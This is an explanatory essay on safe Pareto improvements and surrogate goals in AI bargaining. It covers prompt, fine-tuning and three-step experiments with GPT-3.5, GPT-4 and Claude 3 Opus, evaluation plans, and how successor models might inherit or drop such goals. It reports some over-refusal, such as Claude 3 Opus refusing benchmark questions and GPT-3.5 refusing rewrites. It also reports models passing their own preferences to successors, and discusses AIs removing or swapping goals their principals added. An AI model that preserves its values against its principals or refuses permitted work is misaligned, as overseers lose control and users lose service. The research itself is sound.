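The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threatener burning 1,000 dollars exactly like a threatener spending 1,000 dollars to harm the user. It also included short examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and harmless remarks, so that the model could tell them apart. The researchers didn't include examples of correct decisions, because the correct decision depends on the model. For example, a model that gives in to a certain ordinary threat a quarter of the time should give in to the surrogate threat equally often, and one sample answer can't show this.

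The second method was fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples. Ideally, one would measure how likely the original model is to give in to each ordinary threat, then adjust the model until it is equally likely to give in to the matching surrogate threat. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only sample answers, not probabilities. The researchers also wanted the model to reason in writing before deciding, and calculating its chance of giving in would then require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that ends in that decision, which isn't feasible.

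They instead collected the model's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats, so it learned to respond to a threat of burning money with reasoning about the ordinary threat. The researchers found that this worked surprisingly well, given that the mismatch might have confused the model. They also trained it on ordinary threats, to keep its responses to them the same, and on refusals of pointless threats.

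In other versions, the training answers came from GPT-4, a stronger model. GPT-4 gave in to threats at a different rate from the original model, so the researchers discarded some of its answers to match the original rate. For example, if the original model gave in to an ordinary threat 2 times out of 10 and GPT-4 gave in 5 times out of 10, they would remove concessions until there were 2 for every 8 refusals. Training the model on its own answers still worked better than training it on GPT-4's answers to the same ordinary threats.

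The third method split the task into three steps, with a separate request to the model for each:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text, replacing the burning with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text. If it found no surrogate threat in the first step, it responds to the original text.

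In one example for the second step, an author threatens to burn 500,000 dollars unless a publisher spends 300,000 dollars more on promoting the author's books. In the rewritten text, the author instead threatens to leave the publisher, at the same cost of 500,000 dollars.

The fourth method used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting. They trained it on 71 of the scenarios and kept the other 30 for testing.

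### Why the steps need separate contexts

A language model's answer can depend on everything in its context, the text it receives with a request. If a model performed all three steps in one context, that context would still contain the original threat when the model decided whether to give in. The model might reason that burning money would not harm the user, and refuse more often. The explanation of surrogate goals might also influence the model, for example by making it answer more like a game theory textbook.

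With separate contexts, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response must be the same as it would have been to an ordinary threat, apart from random variation. This addresses a version of Kovařík's objection within a single agent. The merchant in the caravan example gains by resisting once he knows that the bandits are unarmed, but here the deciding model is never given the equivalent information.

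Oesterheld and colleagues considered asking a model to do all three steps in a single context, but instead tested a prompt that differed more from their method. The results therefore can't show how much of the method's advantage comes from using separate contexts and how much from dividing the task into easier parts.

### Measuring the error

Let $p_s$ be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat in scenario $s$, and let $q_s$ be the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average squared difference across scenarios:

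$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[(q_s-p_s)^2\right].$$

An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The model would have the same average error if it were off by 32 points in one of the 101 scenarios and exactly right in the rest. A threatener who could find that scenario might exploit it, so a low average doesn't guarantee that the agent is reliable in every scenario.

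The researchers couldn't observe the probabilities directly, so they estimated them from 20 answers to each threat. With so few answers, chance alone makes two identical models look different. If both give in half the time, the squared difference between the observed rates is 0.025 on average, as though they differed by about 16 points. The researchers removed this bias by subtracting an estimate of the random variation:

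$$(\bar X-\bar Y)^2-\frac{s_X^2}{n}-\frac{s_Y^2}{n}.$$

Here $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the two observed rates, $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances of the individual answers, and $n$ is 20. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is close to zero.

### Results and side effects

The tested models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and both did much better than the simple prompt. A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged, so the researchers looked for several kinds of side effect.

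| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match between surrogate and ordinary threats** | Much worse than the others | Closest | Close second |
| **Change in responses to ordinary threats** | Large | None detected | None detected |
| **Pointless threats** | Varied by model | Generally good | Good across models |
| **Change when money may burn but nobody makes a threat** | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points, with the prompt added | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model |
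| **Scores on standard benchmarks** | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

For the row on money burning without a threat, the researchers built a separate set of 1,216 situations, 950 in which the money might burn by accident and 266 in which somebody plans to burn it. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for instance, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. The three-step method mostly avoids such mistakes because the model responds to the original text if it detects no surrogate threat. The researchers therefore favour this method overall, although fine-tuning matched the threats slightly better.

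Fine-tuning's small advantage over the three-step method may partly reflect differences between models or scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested it on the 32 scenarios they had left out of its training. When they tried the three-step method on GPT-3.5, it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

The standard benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the ability to avoid common misconceptions. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of them, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4, a similarly capable model, did no worse on the capability tests but refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and attitudes.

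That last test found little or no change in the models' opinions, but it was quite weak. The researchers chose 100 statements for each of 22 traits, such as narcissism and a desire for power. Only 197 of the 2,200 statements got a valid answer from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts, two were about narcissism and none were about a desire for wealth.

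### What carries over to newer models

The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models they used are several generations old. The poor result for the simple prompt is probably the least reliable guide to current systems, because newer models follow complicated instructions better and might succeed with a prompt alone. But the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 suggests that greater ability doesn't by itself prevent side effects.

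The case for the three-step method depends less on which model is used. The method should help any model that can recognise and rewrite the threats accurately, and newer models should be better at both. The fine-tuning result is harder to extend to other models because it comes from one old model making a single choice between two answers. It also doesn't show whether such a disposition would survive further training.

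Rewriting a threat may be harder in practice than it was in the experiment. The scenarios usually made it clear what the threatener would otherwise have threatened and what that would have cost. The restaurant owner, for example, knows roughly how much the company would have to spend to spread rumours. A real threatener might say only that it will burn 10,000 dollars. The agent would then have to guess what else the threatener could have done with the money, and the agent might give in or refuse depending on that guess.

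Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that the target of a threat often has more than two options. Bob could respond to a threat of hostile advertisements by preparing his own advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party whom burning money would not affect. In such cases, it is unclear what the agent should do, so one cannot train it on correct answers or score it against them.

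They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat. Such a test would also give the threatener an active role, which it didn't have in the experiment. Alice will switch to burning money only if she believes Bob's agent really minds it, and the experiment didn't test whether another agent would believe this.

### Whether models keep the option open

The models in this experiment didn't have to come up with surrogate goals or decide whether to use one. An AI that chose its own bargaining strategy might never consider an SPI, or might make a commitment that rules one out. The Center on Long-Term Risk set out plans to test for this in April 2026. In its research agenda, DiGiovanni lists the failures that the tests should look for:

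- A model makes or recommends a commitment that may be incompatible with an SPI, including when a user asks for one.
- It fails to suggest or use an SPI in a situation that clearly calls for one.
- It has a definition of SPIs in front of it but still misidentifies them or gets their properties wrong.
- It understands the definition but reasons badly, for example by rejecting an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
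- It treats a question that experts still dispute as settled.
- It makes a high-stakes commitment without first looking into SPIs, although it has good reason to, and enough time and tools.

DiGiovanni wants to look for unambiguous mistakes rather than count every refusal to use an SPI as a failure, since there can be good reasons to refuse. The tests would start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and later to more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The Center also wants to find out whether simple measures, such as giving the models material about SPIs to read, improve their behaviour.

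The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to share the findings with safety teams at AI companies, but worries that attempts to correct the failures could backfire. For example, it notes in the version of the agenda it posted on a public forum that a model might learn to put off commitments for too long, including ones that would support an SPI.

*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a follow-up guide, describes how to run the first tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The guide builds on some initial attempts, and the agenda links to one preliminary example. The Center has not published failure rates or a comparison of models, so there is no public measure of how often current systems make these mistakes. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how well results from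 today's models will apply to future ones.

The best available evidence on how well models reason about SPIs is an informal remark in the agenda. In the Center's experience, current models were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, although they helped with some tasks. The remark includes no model names or scores, and newer models may do better.

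Models do much better at the related but more concrete task of reasoning about code in program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the best models scored above 85% on a test of this skill. Models also wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. An agent would need similar skills to use a renegotiation program, but it could correctly predict what an opponent's program will do and still misjudge whether offering a fallback would encourage the opponent to demand more.

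The Center is developing a benchmark of research tasks on SPIs to replace its informal impression with measurements. The tasks include finding errors in theoretical claims, proving results, and spotting where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". Some ask the model to reproduce results that the Center hasn't published, so it can't recall the answers. The Center mainly wants to learn which parts of its research it can hand over to AI systems. For now, it plans to keep the benchmark private and not offer it to AI companies for training, because better conceptual reasoning could also have harmful uses.

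## What stops parties from adopting such instructions

Even an AI that understood safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) perfectly could have good reasons to refuse one, mainly because the other parties may ask for more once they expect conflict to do little harm. Parties may also fail to adopt an SPI they would have accepted, for instance because they made an incompatible commitment before they thought of the SPI.

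### Demands that grow when conflict gets cheaper

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a resource worth 100, and each locks in a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise they fight, which leaves each with −20. An SPI would replace the fight with a milder one that leaves each with 0.

Alice is choosing between demanding 50 and demanding 60. She thinks there is an 85% chance that Bob will demand 40 and a 15% chance that he will demand 50. A demand of 50 is safe in both cases, while a demand of 60 leads to a clash if Bob demands 50. Her average payoffs are:

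| | If a clash means a real fight | If the SPI applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 50** | 50 | 50 |
| **Alice demands 60** | 48 | 51 |

If Alice sees whether Bob has joined the SPI before she sets her demand, she will demand 60 if he has and 50 if he hasn't. A Bob who wants 50 then gets 0 by joining and 50 by staying out, so he stays out. DiGiovanni expects parties to anticipate this, and to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. There are two candidates for what this condition means:

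- **Participation independence:** Alice demands the same as she would have if Bob hadn't joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** Alice demands the same as she would have if she had known, before setting her demand, that Bob wouldn't join.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, it demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart wouldn't. Alice behaves like this if she has to set her demand before she learns what Bob has done, and feels sure that he will join. She demands 60 and is stuck with it. A Bob who demands 50 then faces the top row of this table, which shows his payoffs:

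| | Bob joins | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 60** | 0 | −20 |
| **Alice demands 50** | 50 | 50 |

Under participation independence, Bob's decision to join can't move Alice from the bottom row to the top one. Within either row, joining is never worse for him than staying out, and this is the main argument for the condition. Renegotiation programs automatically satisfy the condition if the parties submit them independently, because neither party can react to the other's choice and renegotiation doesn't change the original demands. In that setting, participation independence and the assumptions about parties who opt out are enough to make each party willing to use an SPI.

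However, participation independence allows Alice to choose the top row because of what she expects Bob to do. Bob then gets 0, although he would have got 50 if she had expected him to stay out. Foreknowledge independence rules this out.

DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, but gives one argument for it. Suppose Alice's developers equip her to use an SPI and Bob turns out not to use SPIs. If she satisfies foreknowledge independence, she makes the same demand as she would have without the SPI, so the developers have done no harm. If she doesn't, she demands 60, and she estimates a 15% chance of a real fight that would not have happened otherwise.

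In the example, Bob does better if he can convince Alice early on that he will never join, because she then demands 50 instead of the 60 he would face as a willing participant. Foreknowledge independence removes this reason to opt out in advance, which participation independence leaves in place.

But foreknowledge independence is harder to enforce. Once Alice has locked in a demand of 60 and Bob has locked in 50, Bob still gains 20 by joining the SPI. He can deter her only by committing beforehand to stay out if she inflates her demand. If Alice believes he has done this, she should demand 50, since demanding 60 is worth only 48 to her without the SPI.

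DiGiovanni also gives provisional formal definitions. Let $p_i$ be the program to which agent $i$ actually adds the SPI, $f_i(p_i)$ the version with the SPI added, and $d(\cdot)$ the demands a program makes. Both conditions require demand preservation, $d(f_i(p_i))=d(p_i)$. Let $p_i^P$ be the program $i$ would have chosen if the others had left the SPI out of their programs, and $p_i^F$ the program $i$ would have chosen if $i$ had believed they would leave it out. Participation independence also requires $p_i=p_i^P$, and foreknowledge independence also requires $p_i=p_i^F$.

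### Proving what one would have done

If Bob joins, he never sees what Alice's agent would have demanded if he had stayed out, so he needs some way to verify it. The players that DiGiovanni and colleagues study can read each other's source code, so Bob could run Alice's program against a version of his own that doesn't renegotiate, then compare the demands.

No one can tell from Alice's code alone whether she satisfies foreknowledge independence, because that depends on which program she would have written if she had held different beliefs. She might submit "always demand 60" because she would have demanded 60 anyway or because she was counting on the SPI.

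A surrogate goal might make this easier. Suppose Alice hands the whole negotiation to an AI that dislikes the mild fight exactly as much as the real one. For this AI, a clash is worth −20 with or without the SPI, so a demand of 60 is worth 48 either way and the AI always prefers 50. Bob then only needs to check that the AI has this goal and that Alice has really left the decision to it. DiGiovanni lists this as a possibility to investigate.

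Checking a goal may be difficult too. In the 2018 post on obstacles to surrogate goals, Baumann describes a tension between making a surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with everything else. Observers mostly infer goals from behaviour. For example, somebody who regularly takes trouble to avoid death presumably wants to live. But a well-chosen surrogate goal hardly affects everyday behaviour, since pursuing it would waste resources, so observers have little evidence that it exists. The agent could put some resources into the surrogate goal to make it believable, but this reduces the benefit of having one. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect directly.

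DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions two other tools that might help: interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, and software that keeps an agent's ordinary demands separate from its renegotiation procedure. With such a separation, Bob could check what information reaches the part that sets the demand, instead of trying to predict what that part would do. The three-step method in the language-model experiment used a similar separation. This could show that the demand doesn't depend on whether Bob joins, but it couldn't rule out that the people who designed the demand-setting part were counting on an SPI.

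The token contracts with real stakes in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* largely avoid the problem because observers need to check only what the parties did, but these contracts work in far fewer games.

### Commitments made one after another

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved their result for the case where both players submit their programs at the same time. The incentives change if one party can commit first and show the other its commitment.

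Suppose Alice visibly locks in a demand for 90 of the 100. Bob gets 10 if he gives in and −20 if he resists and they fight, so he gives in. If an SPI replaces the fight with an outcome worth 30 to each, Bob does better by resisting, so Alice gets 30 instead of 90. If she expects this, she will refuse the SPI before making her demand, just as Kovařík's bandits did when they could move first.

With the original SPI, which makes a clash worth 0, Bob still prefers 10 and gives in, so Alice loses nothing. This is the reasoning behind the floor that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee. A fallback that is no better for the other side than giving up everything doesn't reward that side for resisting a demand it has already seen. But the same fallback gave Alice a reason to raise her demand when she was unsure what Bob would ask for, so the conditions on demands are still needed.

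DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but still has to check this more precisely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also caution that the first party might reveal private information by choosing a renegotiation program. For example, Bob might conclude from Alice's choice that she is afraid of a fight.

DiGiovanni has since sketched a more general model, in which two AIs prepare for a negotiation before it starts. At any time, an AI can do one of three things:

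1. It can commit to a constraint on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than 50%. The other AI may learn of this only after a delay.
2. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments.
3. It can prepare in some other way, for instance by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

Bargaining starts once each AI knows which program the other has finally committed to. A party can try to protect itself by refusing information about the other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, hoping she will adapt to it. He has less reason to do this if he can see that she won't learn of his demand until her own program is ready. But Bob can refuse information too, and then both may lock in demands without seeing the other's.

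More speculatively, advanced AIs might be able to respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. Bob could then treat Alice differently depending on whether she had always wanted 60 or wanted it only because she was counting on the SPI, which would make foreknowledge independence easier to enforce.

### Not knowing what a threat costs

Baumann's 2019 model of threats, in *Surrogate goals and private information*, drops the assumption made so far that both parties know what a clash is worth to each side. If everyone knows that a threatener would lose by carrying out a one-off threat, the target can safely refuse. But the threatener may have a private reason to go ahead, such as a reputation to protect. Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the threatener would benefit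 from carrying it out. By refusing, the target would lose 20 on average, which is less than 30, so it refuses and suffers the full harm one time in five.

A surrogate goal prevents this harm only if the threatener prefers to target the surrogate. Let $\theta_O$ and $\theta_S$ be the threatener's payoffs from carrying out a threat against the original goal and against the surrogate goal. The threatener knows both numbers, and the target knows only how likely different values are. If the threatener would carry out a threat with probability $p$ and cause harm $T$, the surrogate goal saves the target, on average,

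$$p\,T\,P(\theta_S>\theta_O).$$

But whenever the surrogate threat is cheaper to carry out, the threatener can also extract more. With the Nash bargaining solution and the credibility parameter $\alpha$ described earlier, this costs the target, on average,

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\theta_S-\theta_O,\,0)\right].$$

In Baumann's example, $\theta_O$ and $\theta_S$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of $\theta_S$ is higher by $\mu$. The target can raise $\mu$ by choosing a surrogate goal that is more convenient to threaten. With $\alpha=1$, the formulas give:

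| $\mu$ | Chance that the threat moves to the surrogate | Average bargaining loss | Net gain if $pT=2$ | Net gain if $pT=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 0.82 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 0.46 | 8.33 |

If the target knew exactly how difficult each threat was for the threatener, it could make the surrogate threat very slightly easier and redirect every threat with almost no loss of bargaining position. Without that knowledge, it has to give up more of its bargaining position to redirect more threats. The more harm it expects from threats, the easier it should make the surrogate.

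Baumann concludes that in some cases no surrogate goal may be worth adopting. In this example, a sufficiently inconvenient surrogate always yields some net gain, but the gain can be negligible. With $pT=0.1$, any surrogate that yields a net gain would redirect fewer than one threat in a billion.

A surrogate goal is therefore no longer strictly safe when the threatener has private information, because the target sometimes pays more than it would have without one. It can still be a very good bet. DiGiovanni expects private information to be common but doubts that it changes the basic conclusions about SPIs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues think their results could be extended to players who don't know each other's payoffs. Baumann's model supports this optimism for threats of severe harm, but not for threats of minor harm.

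### Committing too early or too late

A party may also rule out an SPI without considering it. An agent that irrevocably commits to "demand 60, and fight if they refuse" can't switch to a milder fight later, even if the other side would have agreed to it.

One remedy is to commit in stages. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can adopt a few constraints early and leave its final program open until it has learned more. The order of commitments matters if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence. If Alice sets her demand first, knowing that she will lose nothing in a clash, she picks 60, and giving her AI a surrogate goal afterwards doesn't lower it. If the AI has the goal first and then sets the demand, it picks 50.

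Waiting is also risky, because a conflict may break out before anyone has set up an SPI, or the other party may commit first. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) challenges the common view that people should put off lasting agreements until they know what the world looks like after a rapid AI-driven acceleration of progress. Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, two countries with equal chances of coming out ahead might agree to share the gains, but once one is ahead it has little reason to share.

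SPIs depend less on this kind of shared ignorance, because even a party that is certain of winning has no reason to reject the improvement itself. But a party can set its demand without relying on an SPI only if it hasn't already set a demand that relies on one. A general rule to delay all commitments could therefore do as much harm as committing too hastily.

### Would capable AIs use SPIs anyway?

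If SPIs benefit everyone, AIs capable enough to fight a catastrophic war should also be capable enough to discover and use SPIs. On this view, people don't need to do anything about the obstacles now.

One can go further and argue that capable AIs won't need SPIs, because they can deter unfair demands in other ways. Suppose Alice thinks an even split is fair. If Bob demands 60, she accepts with a probability slightly below seven in eight and otherwise fights. A fight is worth −20 to Bob, so demanding 60 gets him slightly less than 50 on average. If he knows her policy, he has no reason to demand 60.

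The policy works less well against a Bob who committed to 60 before he learned of it, or who sincerely believes that he deserves 60. Alice and Bob then fight about one time in eight. DiGiovanni thinks that even advanced AIs might disagree about what is fair, and the newer model is deliberately built without the assumption that they predict each other's commitments correctly. An SPI would make the remaining fights less destructive, so Alice could combine it with the policy.

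DiGiovanni accepts much of the simpler argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An early AI, or the people overseeing it, might rule out SPIs by mistake, for instance through a strict ban on changing its values. It is also unclear whether general progress in AI will make systems reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Because these conflicts could be catastrophic, the Center thinks even a modest increase in the chance of adoption is worth working for.

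The point about early mistakes is the stronger part of this reply. Models may well become good at reasoning about SPIs, but a later AI's skill won't help much if an earlier commitment already binds it. How much the work matters still depends on how likely adoption is without it, and DiGiovanni doesn't estimate that probability. If it is 99%, the remaining chance of failure is only a tenth of what it would be at 90%.

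### Single combat and counting coup

If people had often used something like SPIs, that would be some evidence that capable agents come up with them unprompted. DiGiovanni suggests single combat and counting coup as possible precedents.

In single combat, two armies each send out a champion to fight and agree to accept the result. This resembles what DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict, in which AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but honour the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. A good simulation would give each side the same chance of winning as the real war, whereas a duel may not.

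In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, war is worth 20 to the stronger side and −20 to the weaker. A duel between evenly matched champions is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it to war. But the weaker side would have accepted even a tiny share to avoid a war, and if a duel replaces war, it has no reason to settle for less than half. A stronger side that expected to negotiate a good deal might therefore refuse to allow duels.

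Giving the weaker side's champion the same 30% chance of winning as its army wouldn't fully solve this, since the weaker side would still hold out for 30. In an SPI, both sides have to keep bargaining as though failure meant a costly war, and a duel doesn't make them do so. The side that loses the duel also still has its army. In the *Iliad*, Menelaus and Paris fight a duel that is supposed to end the Trojan War, but the truce collapses soon afterwards.

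Counting coup is more like a surrogate goal, because warriors attached great importance to a nearly harmless act. A warrior who touched an armed enemy and got away could win as much honour as if he had killed him. But the honour came mainly from the warrior's own people, and the touch didn't settle what the two sides were fighting about. Warriors also counted coup in battles where people died, so it didn't reliably replace killing.

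Both customs show that people can sometimes replace a contest with a less destructive one, but they aren't good evidence that the parties would keep their demands unchanged after the switch, which is the hard part of an SPI.

### What AI companies could do

In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed that researchers should first clear up conceptual confusions and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and the Center built its April agenda around this advice. The Center describes very limited staff capacity as the bottleneck, and planned a four-week online course for August 2026 to bring more people into the field.

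DiGiovanni suggests that companies could include strong norms of impartiality and symmetry in an auditable model specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. This would not require any new bargaining technology. A norm against asking for more merely because conflict has become less damaging would directly address the problem with Alice's demand. Bob could read the norm before deciding whether to join, but he would still need evidence that Alice's AI follows it.

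## Whether successors could inherit such instructions

An AI that follows good bargaining norms today may not be the system that bargains later. Hao and Ho (2026) point out in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that models increasingly help build their successors by generating training data, evaluating intermediate versions and steering training runs. An SPI that one system adopts remains useful only if the next system keeps it and counterparts can tell that it has.

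### What a successor would have to keep

An AI could pass on a safe Pareto improvement to its successor as a conditional rule, a changed goal or a renegotiation clause. Under a conditional rule, the successor keeps its values but replaces real conflict with a mock version if the other side has the same rule. A changed goal makes the successor actually dislike the harmless outcome. A renegotiation clause takes effect only after ordinary bargaining has failed.

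| | What must survive the handover | What a counterpart must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional rule** | The condition, the limits on what the successor may do, and the instruction to treat a mock clash like a real one | All three parts, and that no other instruction overrides them |
| **Changed goal** | The new goal, at the right strength compared with the old ones | That the successor really has the goal and makes the bargaining decisions itself |
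| **Renegotiation clause** | The fallback offer, and its separation from the part that sets demands | What the successor would have demanded without the clause |

The Demand Game shows why each side should care about every part of the other's conditional rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer's instruction forbids armies, sets the payoff of a clash at −5 and applies only if the other side has the same instruction. Suppose both countries give this instruction to their AI systems, and Aliceland's system then builds a successor that lacks one part. Bobbesia's system will keep following the instruction unless Bobbesia notices the change.

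| Part missing from Aliceland's successor | What happens | Payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on armies | The successor arms against an unarmed neighbour | 5, −5 |
| The −5 for a clash | The successor always demands the desert | 2, 0 or 1, 1 |
| The condition | If Bobbesia notices, it can safely arm | −5, 5 |

Aliceland can profit from losing either of the first two parts, so Bobbesia has reason to check again after every handover.

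A perfect copy of the instruction gives Bobbesia only limited protection, because the 2022 theorem assumes the same representatives in both games. If Aliceland switches to a tougher system, the SPI is still safe compared with what the tougher system would have done by default, but Bobbesia may do worse than it would have against the old one. Bobbesia would therefore also want to know whether Aliceland chose a tougher successor because clashes had become less harmful.

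A renegotiation clause may be the easiest of the three to pass on, because it can sit in software around the model. With the separation DiGiovanni suggests, developers could replace the model and keep the clause. But if Aliceland's successor proposes a new replacement for conflict while Bobbesia's older system still proposes the old one, the simplest version of the clause fails and the two sides fight anyway. The older system may also be unable to work out what a more capable successor would have done by default.

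Two parties that train a successor together could avoid some of these problems. DiGiovanni lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might bargain over. Both parties could inspect a clause in that specification before training begins.

A surrogate goal has to keep working as the world changes, which is harder over several generations. Baumann suggests replacing a single surrogate goal with a function that picks one for each environment, so that the surrogate stays about as easy to threaten as the original goal. An AI with several successors would face another problem, which Baumann illustrates with a family. If Alice and her relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threatener can still put pressure on all of them by threatening Alice's life. Successors that share an original goal might therefore need to share a surrogate goal too.

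### What training passes on by itself

Models can pick up values from their predecessors without anyone intending it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) sampled 5,000 questions from each of several datasets and trained three small models on a teacher model's answers. The small models' value preferences moved toward the teacher's, even though the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions.

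But a trait can weaken as it passes down a long line of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations in each of three lineages. The trait appeared in 56% of the tested outputs in the first generation and 21% in the tenth.

Such fading would be a serious problem for a surrogate goal, because the goal has to have a particular strength. Suppose an AI gives in to both ordinary and surrogate threats half the time, and its responses to surrogate threats then fade in the same proportion as that trait, so that it gives in to them only 19% of the time. A threatener who gains 100 from success and loses 100 by carrying out a failed threat would break even with an ordinary threat and lose 62 on average with a surrogate one. The threatener would go back to threatening what the principal cares about.

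The researchers also measured the trait in the models' internal activity, where it faded much less than in their behaviour. A counterpart that checked only for an internal trace of a surrogate goal might therefore overestimate how well the successor would act on it. Neither paper tested surrogate goals, so the results show only that some dispositions can pass between models and that their strength may change in the process.

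An AI might also pass on its preferences deliberately. Hao and Ho asked five open models to configure a successor in a hypothetical situation where no backup of the old model would remain. On average, the models chose to pass on their own preferences in 98% of responses. But nobody was threatening those preferences, and an AI with a surrogate goal has a particular reason to change that one goal in its successor.

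### A successor that delegates again

An AI that builds its own successor violates Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that representatives can't commit further or delegate again. Yudkowsky's objection, described earlier, was that such an AI would leave the added goal out of its successor. Baumann adds that the AI might give its successor a different added goal, replacing the platinum sphere with something else the AI doesn't yet care about.

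A two-generation Demand Game shows how this would work. It extends Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, but neither the extension nor the conclusions drawn from it here are theirs. The parliaments first give the dispute to AIs that can send only the countries' leaders, and that really do value a clash between leaders at −5. These first-generation AIs can build second-generation AIs that make demands by letter instead. If both letters demand the desert, each country gets 1, and the first-generation AIs also value this outcome at 1.

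The first-generation AIs are now in the position the parliaments were in. Each can tell its successor to use only letters and to treat a clash of letters as −5, provided the other side does the same.

| If both sides demand the desert | Value to the parliaments | Value to the first generation | Value to the second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With armies** | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Through their leaders** | 1 | −5 | −5 |
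| **By letter** | 1 | 1 | −5 |

The second generation faces the same bargaining problem as the first. If it also plays isomorphic games in matching ways, the change is an SPI for the first generation, which gains 6 whenever there would have been a clash. The parliaments neither gain nor lose, because neither kind of clash harms them.

The second generation then has the same reason to move on from letters. Nothing in the payoffs ends the chain, but it may end for practical reasons. In the equilibrium where the AIs randomise, a clash happens one time in 36, so each new generation is worth only 1/6 to the AI that builds it. An AI would stop if the effort of building a successor outweighed that gain, or if it ran out of time before the negotiation.

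The parliaments could also try to end the chain by defining the penalty more broadly. If the first generation valued every clash of demands at −5, whether it involved leaders, letters or anything else, it would gain nothing by switching to letters. But it would also have no reason to make failed negotiations less destructive, including in disputes the parliaments hadn't foreseen.

The parliaments can let the chain continue as long as every new kind of clash is harmless to them, but the argument for SPIs doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the AIs can't use letters but can agree to replace a clash between leaders with trade sanctions, which leave each country with −2. The first generation regards this as an improvement because it values a clash between leaders at −5, but for the parliaments it is a loss of 3. An SPI is safe according to the payoffs of whoever gives the instruction, and the first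 generation's payoffs deliberately differ from the parliaments'. The parliaments would therefore have to forbid later changes that are unsafe by their own payoffs.

A chain of surrogate goals could also fail to deflect one-sided threats. Suppose Bob prepares to make a platinum sphere, but Alice's AI hands over to a successor that no longer cares about spheres, so his preparations are wasted. If he expects the surrogate goal to keep changing, he may go back to threatening Alice's life, because every generation still cares about that.

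Small concessions to threateners could also add up. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies a trade-off, since making the surrogate goal the preferred target requires favouring the threatener. Suppose each generation responds to a threat against its new surrogate goal as it would to a threat against the previous one that cost the threatener 1% more. After ten generations, a threat costing about 91 dollars is as effective as one that originally cost 100. If each generation needs to offer 13%, as in the advertising example, a threat costing 29 dollars is enough.

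An AI has less reason to delete a surrogate goal if it minds threats against that goal being carried out exactly as much as threats against the original. If it deleted the sphere goal, threats would target Alice's life again, so the AI would gain nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, the piece of paper was the worst thing that could happen, so the AI had more to gain by deleting that goal.

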